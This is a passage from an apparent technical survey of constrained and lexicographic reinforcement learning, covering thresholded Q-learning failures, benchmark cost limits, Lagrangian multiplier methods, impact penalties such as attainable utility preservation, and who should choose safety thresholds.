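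According to the paper, this design encourages correct behaviour and simplifies the state space that the agent has to learn about. The sum makes the state space simpler because the agent can work out its total impact so far by comparing the current state with the first one, without a separate record of the past. However, the agent receives no net penalty for harm that it reverses in time, such as blocking a fire exit for an hour.

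The experimenters wrote two functions for each test environment, a misspecified reward for training the agent and a separate performance function that captured the behaviour they actually wanted. They compared an ordinary single-objective Q-learning agent with agents that used several lexicographic rules. One rule sets a threshold on safety alone. Another sets thresholds on both safety and task reward, and the agent tries to bring both to acceptable levels before it maximises. This second rule is closer to Simon's satisficing because the task also has a minimum.

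The thresholded agents could find policies that balanced the task against its impact. But Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023) report that during learning, an agent sometimes stopped taking useful actions when the risk of crossing the safety threshold was too high. This corresponds to the table's column with the cap at 0, where only waiting is safe enough.

A looser threshold can also leave the robot stuck if its estimates are wrong. Suppose the threshold is −1 and a few unlucky trips push the robot's estimate for the long corridor from −0.5 down to −1.2. The robot now waits, because waiting is the only action that reaches the threshold. It enters the corridor only when it explores at random, so it gathers little evidence that could correct the estimate. The rule treats a route that is slightly too risky, or only looks too risky, exactly as it treats a disastrous one. Waiting would be what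 the designer had asked for only if every route really exceeded the limit. A smooth penalty leaves some incentive to move. In *Improving performance in multi-objective decision-making in Bottles environments with soft maximin approaches*, Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) found that agents using one smooth function learned a bottle-carrying task, BreakableBottles, faster than agents using the thresholded method.

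### Cost already incurred

Q-learning rests on the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)],

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. The equation holds for ordinary returns because they add up. Whatever the agent has collected so far, the continuation with the higher value gives the higher total, so the agent can forget the past. A cap destroys this property, because the capped total is not the sum of capped parts.

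Suppose the robot may knock over at most two objects per shift. Halfway through, it can drive carefully, knocking over nothing more and making three deliveries, or hastily, knocking over two more objects and making five deliveries. If it has knocked nothing over so far, hasty driving is better because the total stays within the limit. If it has already knocked over one object, hasty driving would bring the total to three, so it should drive carefully. The robot's position and options are the same in both cases, so a rule that compares only future knocks with the limit will pick hasty driving both times.

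According to Tercan and Prabhu, Vamplew and colleagues showed this weakness in 2011. In their experiments, a weighted sum of objectives did better than thresholded Q-learning when rewards arrived along the way, because the thresholded method could not account for rewards already received. Thresholded Q-learning did much better when rewards came only at the end and the trade-off curve had a shape that weighted sums handle badly.

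The usual remedy is to add the running total to the state. Tercan and Prabhu do this for a driver with a toll budget B who wants the most enjoyable trip that the budget allows. The new state is (s, c), where s is the city and c is the money left. The driver receives a reward only on arrival, equal to the pleasure of the destination if c ≥ 0 and to λc, a negative number, if the trip went over budget. As long as every destination gives some pleasure, any trip within budget scores higher than any trip over budget, and a smaller overspend scores higher than a larger one. They prove that ranking complete trips by this single reward gives exactly the same order as the thresholded ordering. The Bellman equation and the standard convergence proofs then apply again.

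The remedy makes the state space larger and can hamper learning. An agent that has not yet discovered how to stay within budget receives only negative rewards at the end of a trip, and may learn to avoid arriving. Vamplew and Foale (2026) note in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* that an agent whose choices depend on past rewards still needs its reward signal after training, unlike an ordinary agent. A simulator can count the robot's knocks during training, but in the office the robot needs a sensor to count them.

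### When chance decides which states the agent reaches

A running total is enough if the threshold applies to each shift separately. A threshold on the average over many shifts, as in a standard CMDP, needs more. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, illustrate the two kinds of aim with a patient, who cares about the result of one course of treatment, and a commuter, who cares about the usual journey time and can put up with a rare bad day. They studied the second kind in a small problem called Space Traders, where a ship flies from planet A to planet B and back, choosing one of three routes each way:

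| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out from A | Indirect | 100% | 12 |
| Out from A | Direct | 90% | 5.5 |
| Out from A | Teleport | 85% | 0 |
| Back from B | Indirect | 100% | 10 |
| Back from B | Direct | 90% | 7.9 |
| Back from B | Teleport | 85% | 0 |

The ship should complete at least 88% of its trips and, subject to that, take as little time as possible. Three of the nine deterministic policies meet the threshold. The fastest of them takes the direct route out and the indirect route back. It succeeds 90% of the time and takes 14.5 units on average, since one ship in ten is lost before the second leg.

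Thresholded Q-learning almost never finds this policy, even with a running total. Any ship at planet B has already survived the first leg, so the direct route home has a 90% chance of success. That meets the threshold, and the direct route is faster than the indirect one, so the agent chooses it however the ship got there. At planet A, the agent must then allow for a 10% loss on the way home. Going out directly would reduce the chance of success to 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is too low, so it goes out indirectly. The resulting policy also succeeds 90% of the time but takes 19.9 units. The running total doesn't help because ships reaching B haven't yet earned any reward for success, so they all have the same total. To choose correctly at B, the agent would need to know how many ships were lost on the way there.

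Ding and colleagues trained the agent twenty times, for 20,000 episodes each. It ended with the best policy once and with the slower one 13 times. Four runs took the indirect route both ways, and two ended with a policy that succeeds only 85% of the time. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a learning rate that shrank to zero, so that single episodes had less and less effect on the estimates. This removed the noise, but all twenty runs ended with the slower policy instead of the best one.

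They tried three repairs:

- **A new reward.** With −1 for a lost ship, and the threshold adjusted to match, the running total at B reflects the risk taken on the first leg. Ten of twenty runs found the best policy, and all twenty did with the shrinking learning rate. The repair stopped working when the experimenters added one more state between the choice of the direct route and the possible loss. None of twenty runs then succeeded.
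- **Statistics on other episodes.** The agent estimates how often it reaches each state and what it earns in episodes that miss it. This found the best policy in 15 runs, or in all twenty with the shrinking rate. But when the experimenters swapped the travel times of the two legs, so that the other 90% policy became the faster one, the agent never settled on it. It still chose the old one in 15 runs, and in all twenty with the shrinking rate. Its statistics included exploratory flights, which made B look harder to reach than it is.
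- **Committing to a whole policy.** The agent picks one of the nine policies before departure and compares their overall results, so no decision depends on the situation at B alone. It was right in 14 runs, and in all twenty with the shrinking rate. The number of policies grows too fast for this to be useful elsewhere: with three actions and twenty states there are about 3.5 billion.

Noise alone caused the six failures in the last experiment, because the agent was comparing complete policies and had no other source of error. In one run, several lucky successes in a row raised the estimated success rate of flying directly both ways from around its true value of 81% to above 88%, and the agent briefly judged that policy the best. An agent with a single objective is less vulnerable to such errors, since an action that it mistakes for the best must be nearly as good. Under TLO, a slight overestimate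 can lead the agent to replace a safe policy with one far below the threshold. Space Traders is a severe example because its best policy clears the threshold by only two percentage points, but Ding and colleagues expect neural networks to make the problem worse by adding errors of their own.

A fixed penalty could not have found the best deterministic policy either. Suppose the ship always returns indirectly, but on the way out it teleports on two-thirds of trips and takes the indirect route on the rest. This mixture also succeeds 90% of the time and takes an average of 13 units instead of 14.5. Whatever weight the designer gives to a lost ship, at least one of the two policies in the mixture must then score higher than the policy that takes 14.5. A designer who accepts randomisation can do better still by teleporting out on 80% of trips, which gives exactly 88% success and an average of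 11.2 units. This policy randomises at only one planet, as CMDP theory predicts for a single limit. TLO is therefore useful mainly to a designer who insists on a deterministic policy or needs to rank limits.

### Never quite reaching the goal

Tercan and Prabhu found another failure, which can occur without randomness or a per-step penalty. In a small maze, the agent's first objective is to reach a goal and its second is to avoid bad tiles. The straight path takes two steps but crosses a bad tile, which a four-step detour avoids. The only reward for the first objective is R at the goal, discounted by γ per step.

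If R = 10 and γ = 0.9, the first step of the detour has a value of γ³R, or 7.29, so the agent will cross the bad tile if the threshold is any higher. When the agent reaches the last corner of the detour, one step from the goal, stepping onto the goal is worth 10. Bumping into the wall and staying put is worth 9, because the estimate assumes that the agent will step onto the goal next time. Both values are above the threshold and neither action touches a bad tile, so the rule ranks them equally. The same tie can occur at the next step, and the agent may never finish.

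Setting the threshold at 10 removes the loitering, but only the final step meets it, and everywhere else the agent takes the shortest path over the bad tile. Without discounting, every action has the value 10, so the agent has no reason to reach the goal. A second objective of saving time would push the agent to finish. Tercan and Prabhu think this is why earlier experiments had not revealed the problem.

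Several changes to the learning rule have been tried. One updates the first-ranked value on the assumption that the agent will take the action the whole rule would choose, rather than the best action for the first objective. This removes the false assumption that the agent will step onto the goal next time, but the values begin to cycle. When the value of loitering is acceptable, the agent may loiter, which lowers that value until it is unacceptable, and then the value recovers. A buffer around the threshold can steady the policy, although the result depends on the starting values.

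Their main proposal adjusts the policy directly instead of using action values. The algorithm improves the first-ranked objective until it meets its threshold, then turns to the next one. After that, each update must stay within a set angle, less than 90 degrees, of the direction that improves each satisfied objective, so that gains on the task do not undo gains in safety. In a maze where avoiding bad tiles ranked first and saving time second, 7 of 10 training runs produced a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes. When reaching the goal ranked first and avoiding the tiles second, 4 of 10 did. This improves on thresholded Q-learning, which fails in both settings, but a method that fails in six of ten runs on a small maze is not ready to enforce a safety requirement.

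### A margin below the best

One response is to replace the absolute threshold with a slack, the amount by which an action may fall short of the best one available. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes" with a journey at most 20% slower than the fastest possible. A slack can always be met, and the designer need not know in advance what level of safety the agent can reach. But it does not guarantee any particular level of safety. For example, if the safest policy knocks over five objects per shift, a slack of one allows six.

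Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib proved in 2015 that a planning method based on slack converges to the desired policy if the slacks are small enough. Tercan and Prabhu object that such slacks are generally too tight to express what a user wants. Slack also doesn't stop the loitering in the maze. The detour's first step is worth 1.71 less than the direct step, so the slack must be at least 1.71 to allow the detour. Staying put at the last corner is worth only 1 less than finishing, so the slack must be below 1 to rule that out. No slack satisfies both conditions unless γ is below about 0.62, and designers normally set γ close to 1.

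In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse, Hammond and colleagues remove the threshold. Their agent maximises safety and uses the task reward only to choose among the policies that do so. Without a cap, the values add up again and the Bellman equation holds for safety, the first objective. Once the safety values converge, the set of safest actions in each state is fixed, and learning the task becomes an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with fewer actions. Their proof repeats this step for each further objective.

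The theorem covers finite problems with bounded rewards, in which the agent keeps trying every action in every state. It also requires a tolerance for deciding when two estimates count as equal, since learned values never match exactly. The tolerance must be positive but smaller than the smallest gap between the values of any two actions, and nobody knows that gap beforehand. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for any tolerance τ, the eventual loss in the first objective is at most τ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this bound is a hundred times the tolerance, because the agent can give up a little safety at every step. A similar bound holds for the second objective but not for a third. The guarantees apply to the policy at the end of training, so the agent may behave unsafely while it learns.

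Another version, for neural network policies, uses the Lagrangian method. It improves safety first and then, more slowly, improves the task reward under the constraint that safety must not fall below the level already reached. That level serves as the threshold, so the threshold is learned during training. In theory this version has the same convergence guarantee as the single-objective method it is built on.

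In the safety tests, Skalse and colleagues compared three lexicographic agents with three constrained ones, ten runs each, in three simulated environments. The comparison is loose because the two groups had different aims. In the first environment, for example, one constrained agent was allowed an expected cost of up to 10, while the lexicographic agents had to minimize it.

That first environment was a cart balancing a pole, with a cost for leaving a safe region. All three lexicographic agents learned fairly safe policies. The one based on Q-learning earned the most reward of the safer agents. The two that adjusted the policy directly reduced cost further but earned less, although an agent can earn a high reward in this environment without ever leaving the safe region.

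The second environment was a large grid with unsafe squares, where the agent moved in a random direction with probability 0.1 at each step. The lexicographic Q-learning agent mostly stayed near the start, and was the safest agent but earned no reward. This is paralysis again, and under strict priority it is the correct behaviour if any journey to the goal carries more risk than staying put. The other two lexicographic agents usually reached the goal and earned the most reward, with about the same safety as two of the constrained agents. They seem to have been useful because they did not minimise cost as far as their instructions required. With a threshold, the designer explicitly sets how much risk the agent may take to do its job.

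In the third environment, a car had to cross an intersection in dense traffic. Every agent, lexicographic or constrained, collided about as often as one that acted at random, but learned to reach its destination more often. Skalse and colleagues describe this as failing gracefully, because an agent that cannot improve the first objective goes on to improve the second. This is a poor outcome for a car. Pure priority requires only the best safety the agent can find, so it sets no collision rate above which the agent should refuse to drive.

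## How do designers choose the number?

The algorithms described so far take the cost limit as given. Ray and colleagues call each threshold "a human-selected hyperparameter", a setting that a person chooses before training. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) write in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that choosing it often takes a lot of tuning and prior knowledge of the environment. What the designer has to know depends on whether the number comes from a physical limit, the record of an existing policy, a benchmark, trial and error, a plot of return against cost, or a gradual loosening that starts close to inaction.

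### Physical and engineering limits

A power line overheats if it carries too much current, so engineers give each line a thermal rating. In *PowerZooJax*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) train agents on simulated power grids with such ratings. In one task, the agent runs a 118-node network for a day, deciding every half hour which of 54 generators to use and how much each should produce. Its reward is minus the operating cost. One safety cost records lines loaded above their rating, and another records shortfalls in reserve capacity.

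The researchers first trained an agent on reward alone with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm. The agent ran the network for £1.58 million a day, with a 36% rate of line overloads and a 7% rate of reserve shortfalls. With an adaptive penalty for each kind of violation, the shortfalls disappeared and the overload rate fell to 6%, but the daily cost rose to £3.50 million.

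Because of the ratings, nobody had to guess how much load a line can bear. But a rating only determines whether a given moment is unsafe, and a CMDP also needs a limit on the accumulated cost, such as the number of overloads allowed per day. A physical standard often supplies only the first of these numbers, the cut-off inside the cost function.

Zero is the obvious limit when any violation is serious. Ganai and colleagues object that designers usually choose a limit above zero, which permits some collisions on average even when the real requirement is none. Their method requires no violations from every starting state where some policy can avoid them, and minimises total violation elsewhere. Designers then have no limit to choose, at least when nothing is random. In a random environment, almost every state carries some chance of a violation, so the agent estimates that chance instead of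 sorting states into safe and unsafe.

Sometimes a physical limit exists but nobody knows its value. *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2021) separates problems with a known safety threshold from those where the experimenter finds out only during or after a trial whether it was safe. Some search methods then need to start from at least one setting that is known to be safe. The experimenter also sets a maximum number of failures, after which the search has to stop. This number can be fairly large if a failure means a crashed simulation, but many methods assume it is zero.

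### The record of an existing policy

A designer can also measure the harm done by a policy already in use and require the new agent to do no worse. This limit is feasible because the existing policy meets it. But the method assumes that this level of harm is acceptable, and that the designer has measured it accurately under the conditions the new agent will face.

Rare harms are hard to estimate accurately. Suppose human-driven carts hit someone three times in 10,000 trips. A 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.6 to 8.8 collisions per 10,000 trips. A limit of three per 10,000 trips could be nearly five times looser than the carts' true rate, or almost three times stricter.

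The running tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to Safety Gym, base their threshold on an existing policy in a weaker sense. A simulated robot earns reward for moving forward and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed limit. According to *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025), the limit is half the top speed the robot reached after a million steps of training with PPO. *V-OCBF* (2025) lists the limits, which include 0.7402 for Hopper, 2.3415 for Walker2D and 3.2096 for HalfCheetah.

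The cut-off, given to four decimal places, depends on how a particular training run went and is unrelated to the speed at which the robot would hurt itself or anyone else. A longer run or a better algorithm could have produced a faster robot, and so a higher cut-off for the same machine and floor. This is harmless in a benchmark, where the aim is to make reward and cost conflict. It would be a backwards way to choose a real speed limit, because the limit would rise with the robot's ability to go fast.

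### Benchmark conventions

Researchers usually set the limit on Safety Gym tasks at 25. If an episode lasts a thousand steps and each unsafe step counts as 1 toward the limit, the agent may be unsafe for 2.5% of the time on average. Using the same limit lets researchers compare algorithms, but the number does not correspond to any injury rate or repair bill.

Researchers set benchmark limits mainly to control how hard the test is. *CRAX* (2026), a safety benchmark, describes its safety bound as adjustable so that users can vary a task's difficulty. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) reports that researchers typically scale limits to each task's difficulty. When it applied a limit of 20 to every task, returns on two tasks fell to near zero for every method, so the methods could no longer be distinguished on those tasks.

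A conventional limit keeps its meaning only if the task and cost function match the benchmark's. If a designer counts collisions instead of unsafe steps, or doubles the episode length, a limit of 25 represents a different level of safety.

### Trial and error

Many designers try several limits and keep the one that works best. For example, *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) tried fixed thresholds of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 25 for an agent that plans with a learned simulator of its environment. The agent scores the predicted danger of each candidate plan and treats a plan as acceptable only if its score is below the threshold. When the threshold was too low, the agent explored little and learning stalled, but raising it sharply increased violations. Performance began to improve only once the scores had fallen below the threshold, so the right setting depended on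 the simulator's errors as well as on the real danger.

Loosening a limit does not always improve performance. *OmniPiano* (2026) trained simulated robot hands to play the piano under a limit on the power used by their motors, and tried limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144. With the constrained algorithm CPO, the two strictest limits gave lower reward and less accurate playing. With CUP, another constrained algorithm, the loosest limit gave the least accurate playing at the end of training. Under the 4.32 limit, both algorithms were still using too much power when training ended. Three seeds and five million steps per setting are too few to show whether that limit is infeasible or just slow to learn.

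*Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) varied the cost limit from 2.8 to 3.3 and measured how often patients' lactate, a blood marker, stayed within safe bounds after the first 20 hours. One version of CPO was almost perfectly safe at some limits in this narrow range and clearly less safe at others. A version that intervened at equal intervals had less extreme results throughout. The paper concludes that designers should choose the limit together with the algorithm and the timing of interventions.

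Trial and error requires a setting where mistakes do little harm and a separate measure of success. In the medical case, that measure was the lactate rate. A designer who has only return and the constrained cost can try more limits and see how much return each one allows, but can't tell which limit is safe enough.

### Reading the frontier

A more systematic approach is to plot the best return available at each level of cost. This curve is the Pareto frontier, the set of policies for which return cannot rise without cost rising too. The four driving styles from the first section already form a small one:

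| Move along the frontier | Extra deliveries | Extra knocks | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creeping to steady | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Steady to brisk | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Brisk to fast | 1 | 5 | 0.2 |

The slope at a given limit is the number of deliveries gained for each additional knock. When theory holds exactly, it equals the Lagrange multiplier at that limit. A limit of five knocks per shift lies on the flat stretch between brisk and fast, so tightening it to three would reduce deliveries by only 0.4. A limit of 0.5 lies on the steep stretch, where tightening it to zero would reduce deliveries by 1.5. The curve has a corner at a limit of three, where a stricter limit loses one delivery per knock avoided and a looser one gains only 0.2 deliveries per knock allowed.

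A corner in the curve is an attractive place for a threshold because much of the return comes before it and little after. But the curve only shows how many deliveries are lost by making the robot safer. If a broken vase is as bad as losing ten deliveries, the robot should move very slowly, however sharp the corner at three is. A designer who knows how many deliveries a vase is worth already has the exchange rate that the threshold was meant to make unnecessary.

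Reading a threshold off the frontier also assumes that the designer can draw the frontier before deployment. Each point may need a full training run, and the designer has to run dangerous policies to measure the harm they cause.

### The frontiers of eight benchmark tasks

In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues drew such frontiers for eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. The March 2026 version reports 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 processor core-hours. In the four navigation tasks, a simple robot circles inside a permitted zone, visits goals, presses buttons or pushes a box. In the other four, the robots Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant run forward under the speed cut-offs described above.

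For each task, the researchers trained PPO with 25 fixed multipliers, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.1 to 10, using ten random seeds per multiplier. Each of the 2,000 runs lasted 35 million steps. The researchers averaged return and cost over the last 5% of training, plotted one against the other and smoothed the curve. They also rescaled the gradients for return and cost so that a multiplier of 1 gave them equal weight in every task. This makes multipliers comparable across tasks, but their values no longer equal the slope of the frontier.

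The multiplier that matched a cost limit of 25 ranged from 0.73 in the box-pushing task to 4.33 in the button task, so a multiplier that suits one task can be several times too large or too small for another.

The frontiers also differ in shape. In the circle task, return rises steeply up to a cost of about 20 and then levels off. In the button task, the slope is roughly constant. For Hopper, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 25, flatter until about 300, and then steep again.

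The same cost limit can be strict in one task and loose in another. With a multiplier updated during training, raising the limit from 10 to 25 barely changed the return in the circle task, from 42.4 to 41.8, because the robot can stay inside the zone and still earn most of the available reward. In the goal task, the same change raised the return from 6.6 to 22.8. A limit of 25 is much stricter in the button task, where returns reach roughly 30 at costs above 100, but the best method that kept its average cost within 25 earned 5.4.

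Spoor and colleagues recommend testing algorithms at both a restrictive and a less restrictive limit:

| Task | Recommended limits |
|---|---|
| Circle | 20 and 150 |
| Goal | 15 and 40 |
| Button | 50 and 150 |
| Push | 10 and 50 |
| Hopper | 5, 200 and 400 |
| Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant | 5 and 400 |

The usual limit of 25 is not on the list. The listed limits are meant for comparing algorithms, not as safe operating levels. For example, a limit of 400 over a thousand steps lets a robot exceed its speed cut-off 40% of the time.

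A steeper slope doesn't necessarily mean a more restrictive limit, because multiplying every reward by 1,000 makes the slope 1,000 times steeper without making the limit any harder on the robot. Spoor and colleagues find steeper slopes in the running tasks than in navigation and conclude that the running tasks are more restrictive, though they attribute the steeper slopes to the different scales of return and cost. A better way to compare tasks would be to measure the percentage of the return lost when the limit falls by, say, 10%.

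The measured curve also shows only what one algorithm achieved with one training budget, not the true frontier. If an agent can mix policies, the best return is a concave function of the cost limit, so its slope can never increase as the limit loosens. Hopper's curve breaks this rule when it steepens again at 300, so a mixture of a low-cost and a high-cost policy would beat some of the points between them. Smoothing, variation between seeds and incomplete training could all produce this shape. The curve also depended on the algorithm in a preliminary test on the circle task, where SAC, which reuses old experience, gave a less favourable curve than PPO.

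### When training misses the limit

The remaining 480 runs compared three ways of setting the multiplier: keeping it fixed at the value the earlier sweep had matched to the limit, adjusting it with the ordinary gradient update, and adjusting it with the PID rule. The table gives the mean return over ten seeds, with the mean cost in brackets. A dagger marks a mean cost above the limit, and bold type marks the highest return among the methods that met the limit.

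| Task | Limit | Fixed | Gradient | PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 10 | **43.4 (3.9)** | 42.4 (9.6) | 41.3 (4.1) |
| Circle | 25 | 45.2 (4.8) | 41.8 (19.9) | **46.1 (23.4)** |
| Goal | 10 | 5.8 (8.5) | **6.6 (9.1)** | 22.3 (27.5)† |
| Goal | 25 | 23.8 (25.5)† | 22.8 (25.5)† | 24.7 (30.8)† |
| Button | 10 | 0.3 (11.4)† | **0.5 (7.8)** | 3.8 (15.6)† |
| Button | 25 | 3.8 (14.1) | 5.6 (26.7)† | **5.4 (24.9)** |
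| Push | 10 | 0.9 (11.9)† | **0.6 (8.9)** | 2.0 (10.7)† |
| Push | 25 | 5.0 (28.1)† | 4.4 (25.4)† | **5.5 (20.4)** |
| Hopper | 25 | 1,292 (6.3) | **1,683 (24.5)** | 1,444 (26.6)† |
| Hopper | 400 | 1,980 (429)† | 1,683 (358) | **1,713 (347)** |
| Walker2d | 25 | 2,669 (3.0) | **3,128 (22.6)** | 3,132 (29.8)† |
| Walker2d | 400 | 4,334 (410)† | **3,400 (382)** | 4,089 (418)† |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | 2,862 (4.8) | 2,746 (22.3) | **2,965 (16.8)** |
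| HalfCheetah | 400 | **4,089 (284)** | 2,940 (315) | 3,366 (387) |
| Ant | 25 | −2,602 (0.5) | 3,387 (27.8)† | **3,332 (18.6)** |
| Ant | 400 | 4,023 (506)† | **2,727 (323)** | 2,204 (377) |

No method is best in every case, and the ranking depends on the limit. In navigation, the gradient update was best in three of four tasks at a limit of 10, while PID was best in three of four at 25. Testing only at 10 could have led a researcher to the opposite conclusion from testing only at 25.

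The mean cost was above the limit in 18 of the 48 cases: seven with a fixed multiplier, four with the gradient update and seven with PID. Some of these misses are tiny, such as 25.4 against a limit of 25. The largest in proportion is PID's 27.5 against a limit of 10 in the goal task, where the penalty may not have had time to grow. The integral constant was only 0.0001. If the multiplier changes once per 20,000 steps, it changes 1,750 times during training, and an excess cost of 17 at every change would raise it by about 3, whereas the fixed multiplier matched to this limit was 4.67. Spoor and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one PID setting, with no derivative term, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a tuned controller would do.

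A fixed multiplier can also keep the cost far below the limit. In the circle task with a limit of 25, it produced a cost of only 4.8. PID used almost the whole limit, and its return was 0.9 higher, a difference no larger than the variation between seeds. On these figures, the designer could cut the limit to 5 and lose about 2% of the return. The smoothed frontier is still steep at that point, however, so it helps to check individual runs before trusting the curve.

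Some agents did not benefit from a looser limit. When the limit for Ant rose from 25 to 400, the gradient method's return fell from 3,387 to 2,727. A looser limit still allows every policy that the tighter one did, so it cannot lower the best achievable return, and the loss must come from training.

Individual runs can also exceed the limit even when their average is within it. HalfCheetah's winning result at a limit of 400 has a mean cost of 284 and a standard deviation of 428. Costs cannot be negative, so a spread that wide is possible only if some runs went far above 400. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they need. PID's result in the circle task, with a limit of 25 and a standard deviation of 6.6, gives a rough idea of how much stricter. If costs follow a bell curve, about 40% of runs exceed the limit, and keeping 95% of them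 within it would require a mean cost of about 14.

### Loosening an impact allowance

A designer who has neither a standard nor a frontier can start with an agent that does almost nothing and give it more freedom until it becomes useful. Alexander Turner proposed this for attainable utility preservation (AUP), a way of penalising side effects. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the agent a set of auxiliary goals besides its task. The penalty for an action is the total change in how well the agent could pursue those goals, compared with doing nothing:

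penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)|

AUP reward = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / scale(s).

Here Qᵢ is the reward the agent could still collect if it pursued auxiliary goal i from then on. The scale is the sum of these values after doing nothing, and dividing by it makes the penalty independent of the units of reward. Breaking a machine gets a large penalty because it lowers Qᵢ for every goal that needs the machine. Gaining power also gets a large penalty because the formula counts increases in Qᵢ as well as decreases.

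Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds, using randomly generated auxiliary goals. In one of them, the agent can reach its destination by irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner or by taking a route that leaves the crate free. When λ was small, the agent caused the side effect. When λ was above 1, it never finished the task. Reaching the goal earned 1 point and ended the episode, which put every auxiliary goal out of reach, so the scaled penalty was exactly 1 and the net reward was 1 − λ. The useful settings therefore lay below 1 but above the point where side effects began. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ until the agent behaves effectively, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

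This procedure needs a sensible starting point and a sensible size of step. Turner's earlier post, *Towards a New Impact Measure*, proposes measuring both in paperclips. The agent has access to a device that makes one paperclip with a tiny amount of energy, and the penalty for using it becomes the unit of impact. With a budget of N units, the agent rates a plan as

task utility − total penalty / (N × penalty for one paperclip).

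Utility lies between 0 and 1, and doing nothing has no penalty. An action with a penalty of more than N units scores below zero, so doing nothing scores higher. N therefore sets both a ceiling on impact and the weight of the penalty. The operators start with a small N, raise it slowly and stop as soon as the agent is useful, because they cannot know in advance which new plans a larger N will allow.

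Lindner and colleagues object that tuning in fixed steps can jump straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour. They also cite an earlier argument that the range of useful weights can be very small and hard to find safely. In an invented example, a robot can wait, with no reward and no impact, work carefully, for a reward of 6 and an impact of 5, or work recklessly, for a reward of 15 and an impact of 13. Careful work scores highest only when the weight λ is between 1.125 and 1.2. An operator who lowers λ from 3 in steps of 0.5 sees the robot wait at 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.5, and then work recklessly at 1.

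A direct limit on impact would have been easier to tune here. An operator raising the limit one unit at a time would see careful work at 5 and could stop well before the limit allowed reckless work at 13. This advantage depends on the rewards. If the reward for reckless work were only 7, careful work would score highest for every λ from 0.125 to 1.2, which is proportionally a much wider range than 5 to 13. Small steps in λ are most dangerous when the harmful plan has a much higher reward.

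Kim and colleagues give a condition for a safe step. If safety changes by at most L for each unit of change in a setting, and a tested setting has a safety value of at least l, then a new setting at distance D is safe if l − L · D ≥ h, where h is the lowest acceptable value. For example, suppose a robot at its current speed stops 0.5 metres short of an obstacle, the smallest acceptable gap is 0.2 metres, and each extra metre per second shrinks that gap by at most 1 metre. Its speed can then safely rise by 0.3 metres per second. No such L exists for the penalty weight λ in the invented case, because the best plan changes as λ passes 1.125 and impact jumps from 5 to 13, however small the step. The operator needs some other assurance that a useful plan will appear well before a catastrophic one.

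The procedure also assumes that inaction is safe. Lindner and colleagues note that this may be true of a cleaning robot but is false for a car already on a highway, where doing nothing probably ends in a crash. The designer of such a system has to start from a policy known to be safe, and Lindner and colleagues consider designing one for continuous control an open problem. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the hand-tuned weight with one that the system adjusts during use, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of bad outcomes, but someone must still decide what rate is acceptable.

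### Who decides when there is no standard

Without an outside standard, whoever configures the training run chooses the number, even if only by leaving a default in place. The harm often falls on other people, such as the office staff whose vases break or the patients whose treatment the agent selects. The person who sets the limit may also gain from a looser one.

Gradually loosening an impact budget is especially open to abuse. *Towards a New Impact Measure* concedes a critic's point that the scheme is "just asking to be abused by greedy (human) reasoning". The operators decide when the agent is useful enough, and they can keep raising the budget because each increase makes the agent a little more useful and the last one did no visible harm. The post defends the scheme on the ground that there is no apparent robust, automatic way to find the lowest workable and safe impact level without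 building in human values.

A frontier creates the same temptation and puts a figure on it. In the power-grid task, the safer agent cost £1.92 million a day more than the unconstrained one, and anyone who sees that figure has a reason to ask whether a few more overloads would matter. If the parties fix the limit before they see the figure, they avoid that pressure, but they may pick a limit that no policy can meet or one that they could have tightened with almost no loss on the main objective. As a compromise, the engineers can draw the frontier, and someone accountable for the harm can choose the point on it and record the reason.

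The person choosing the number can make a real choice only if it means something outside the training code. Office staff can discuss whether two knocked objects per shift is acceptable, but they can't say whether λ should be 0.67. Even a meaningful limit doesn't guarantee the outcome. In the medical experiment, different algorithms produced different safety rates at the same limit, and over a third of Spoor and colleagues' averages missed their limits. It therefore makes sense for the people accountable for the harm to set the rate that the finished agent must achieve in testing, and for the engineers to train with whatever stricter limit gets it there.

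## Can the threshold be learned or adjusted instead of fixed in advance?

A designer who doesn't know the right limit can leave part of the choice to a procedure. Researchers have tried inferring the limit from human behaviour or judgements, estimating it from noisy samples, training one policy that takes the limit as an input, and loosening a limit that reduces return too much. All four are open to the same objection: the limit was meant to stop task reward from offsetting damage, and an adjustable limit might fail to do so. How serious this is depends on what can change the limit, and especially on whether the agent's own reward can.

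### Why behaviour alone does not reveal the threshold

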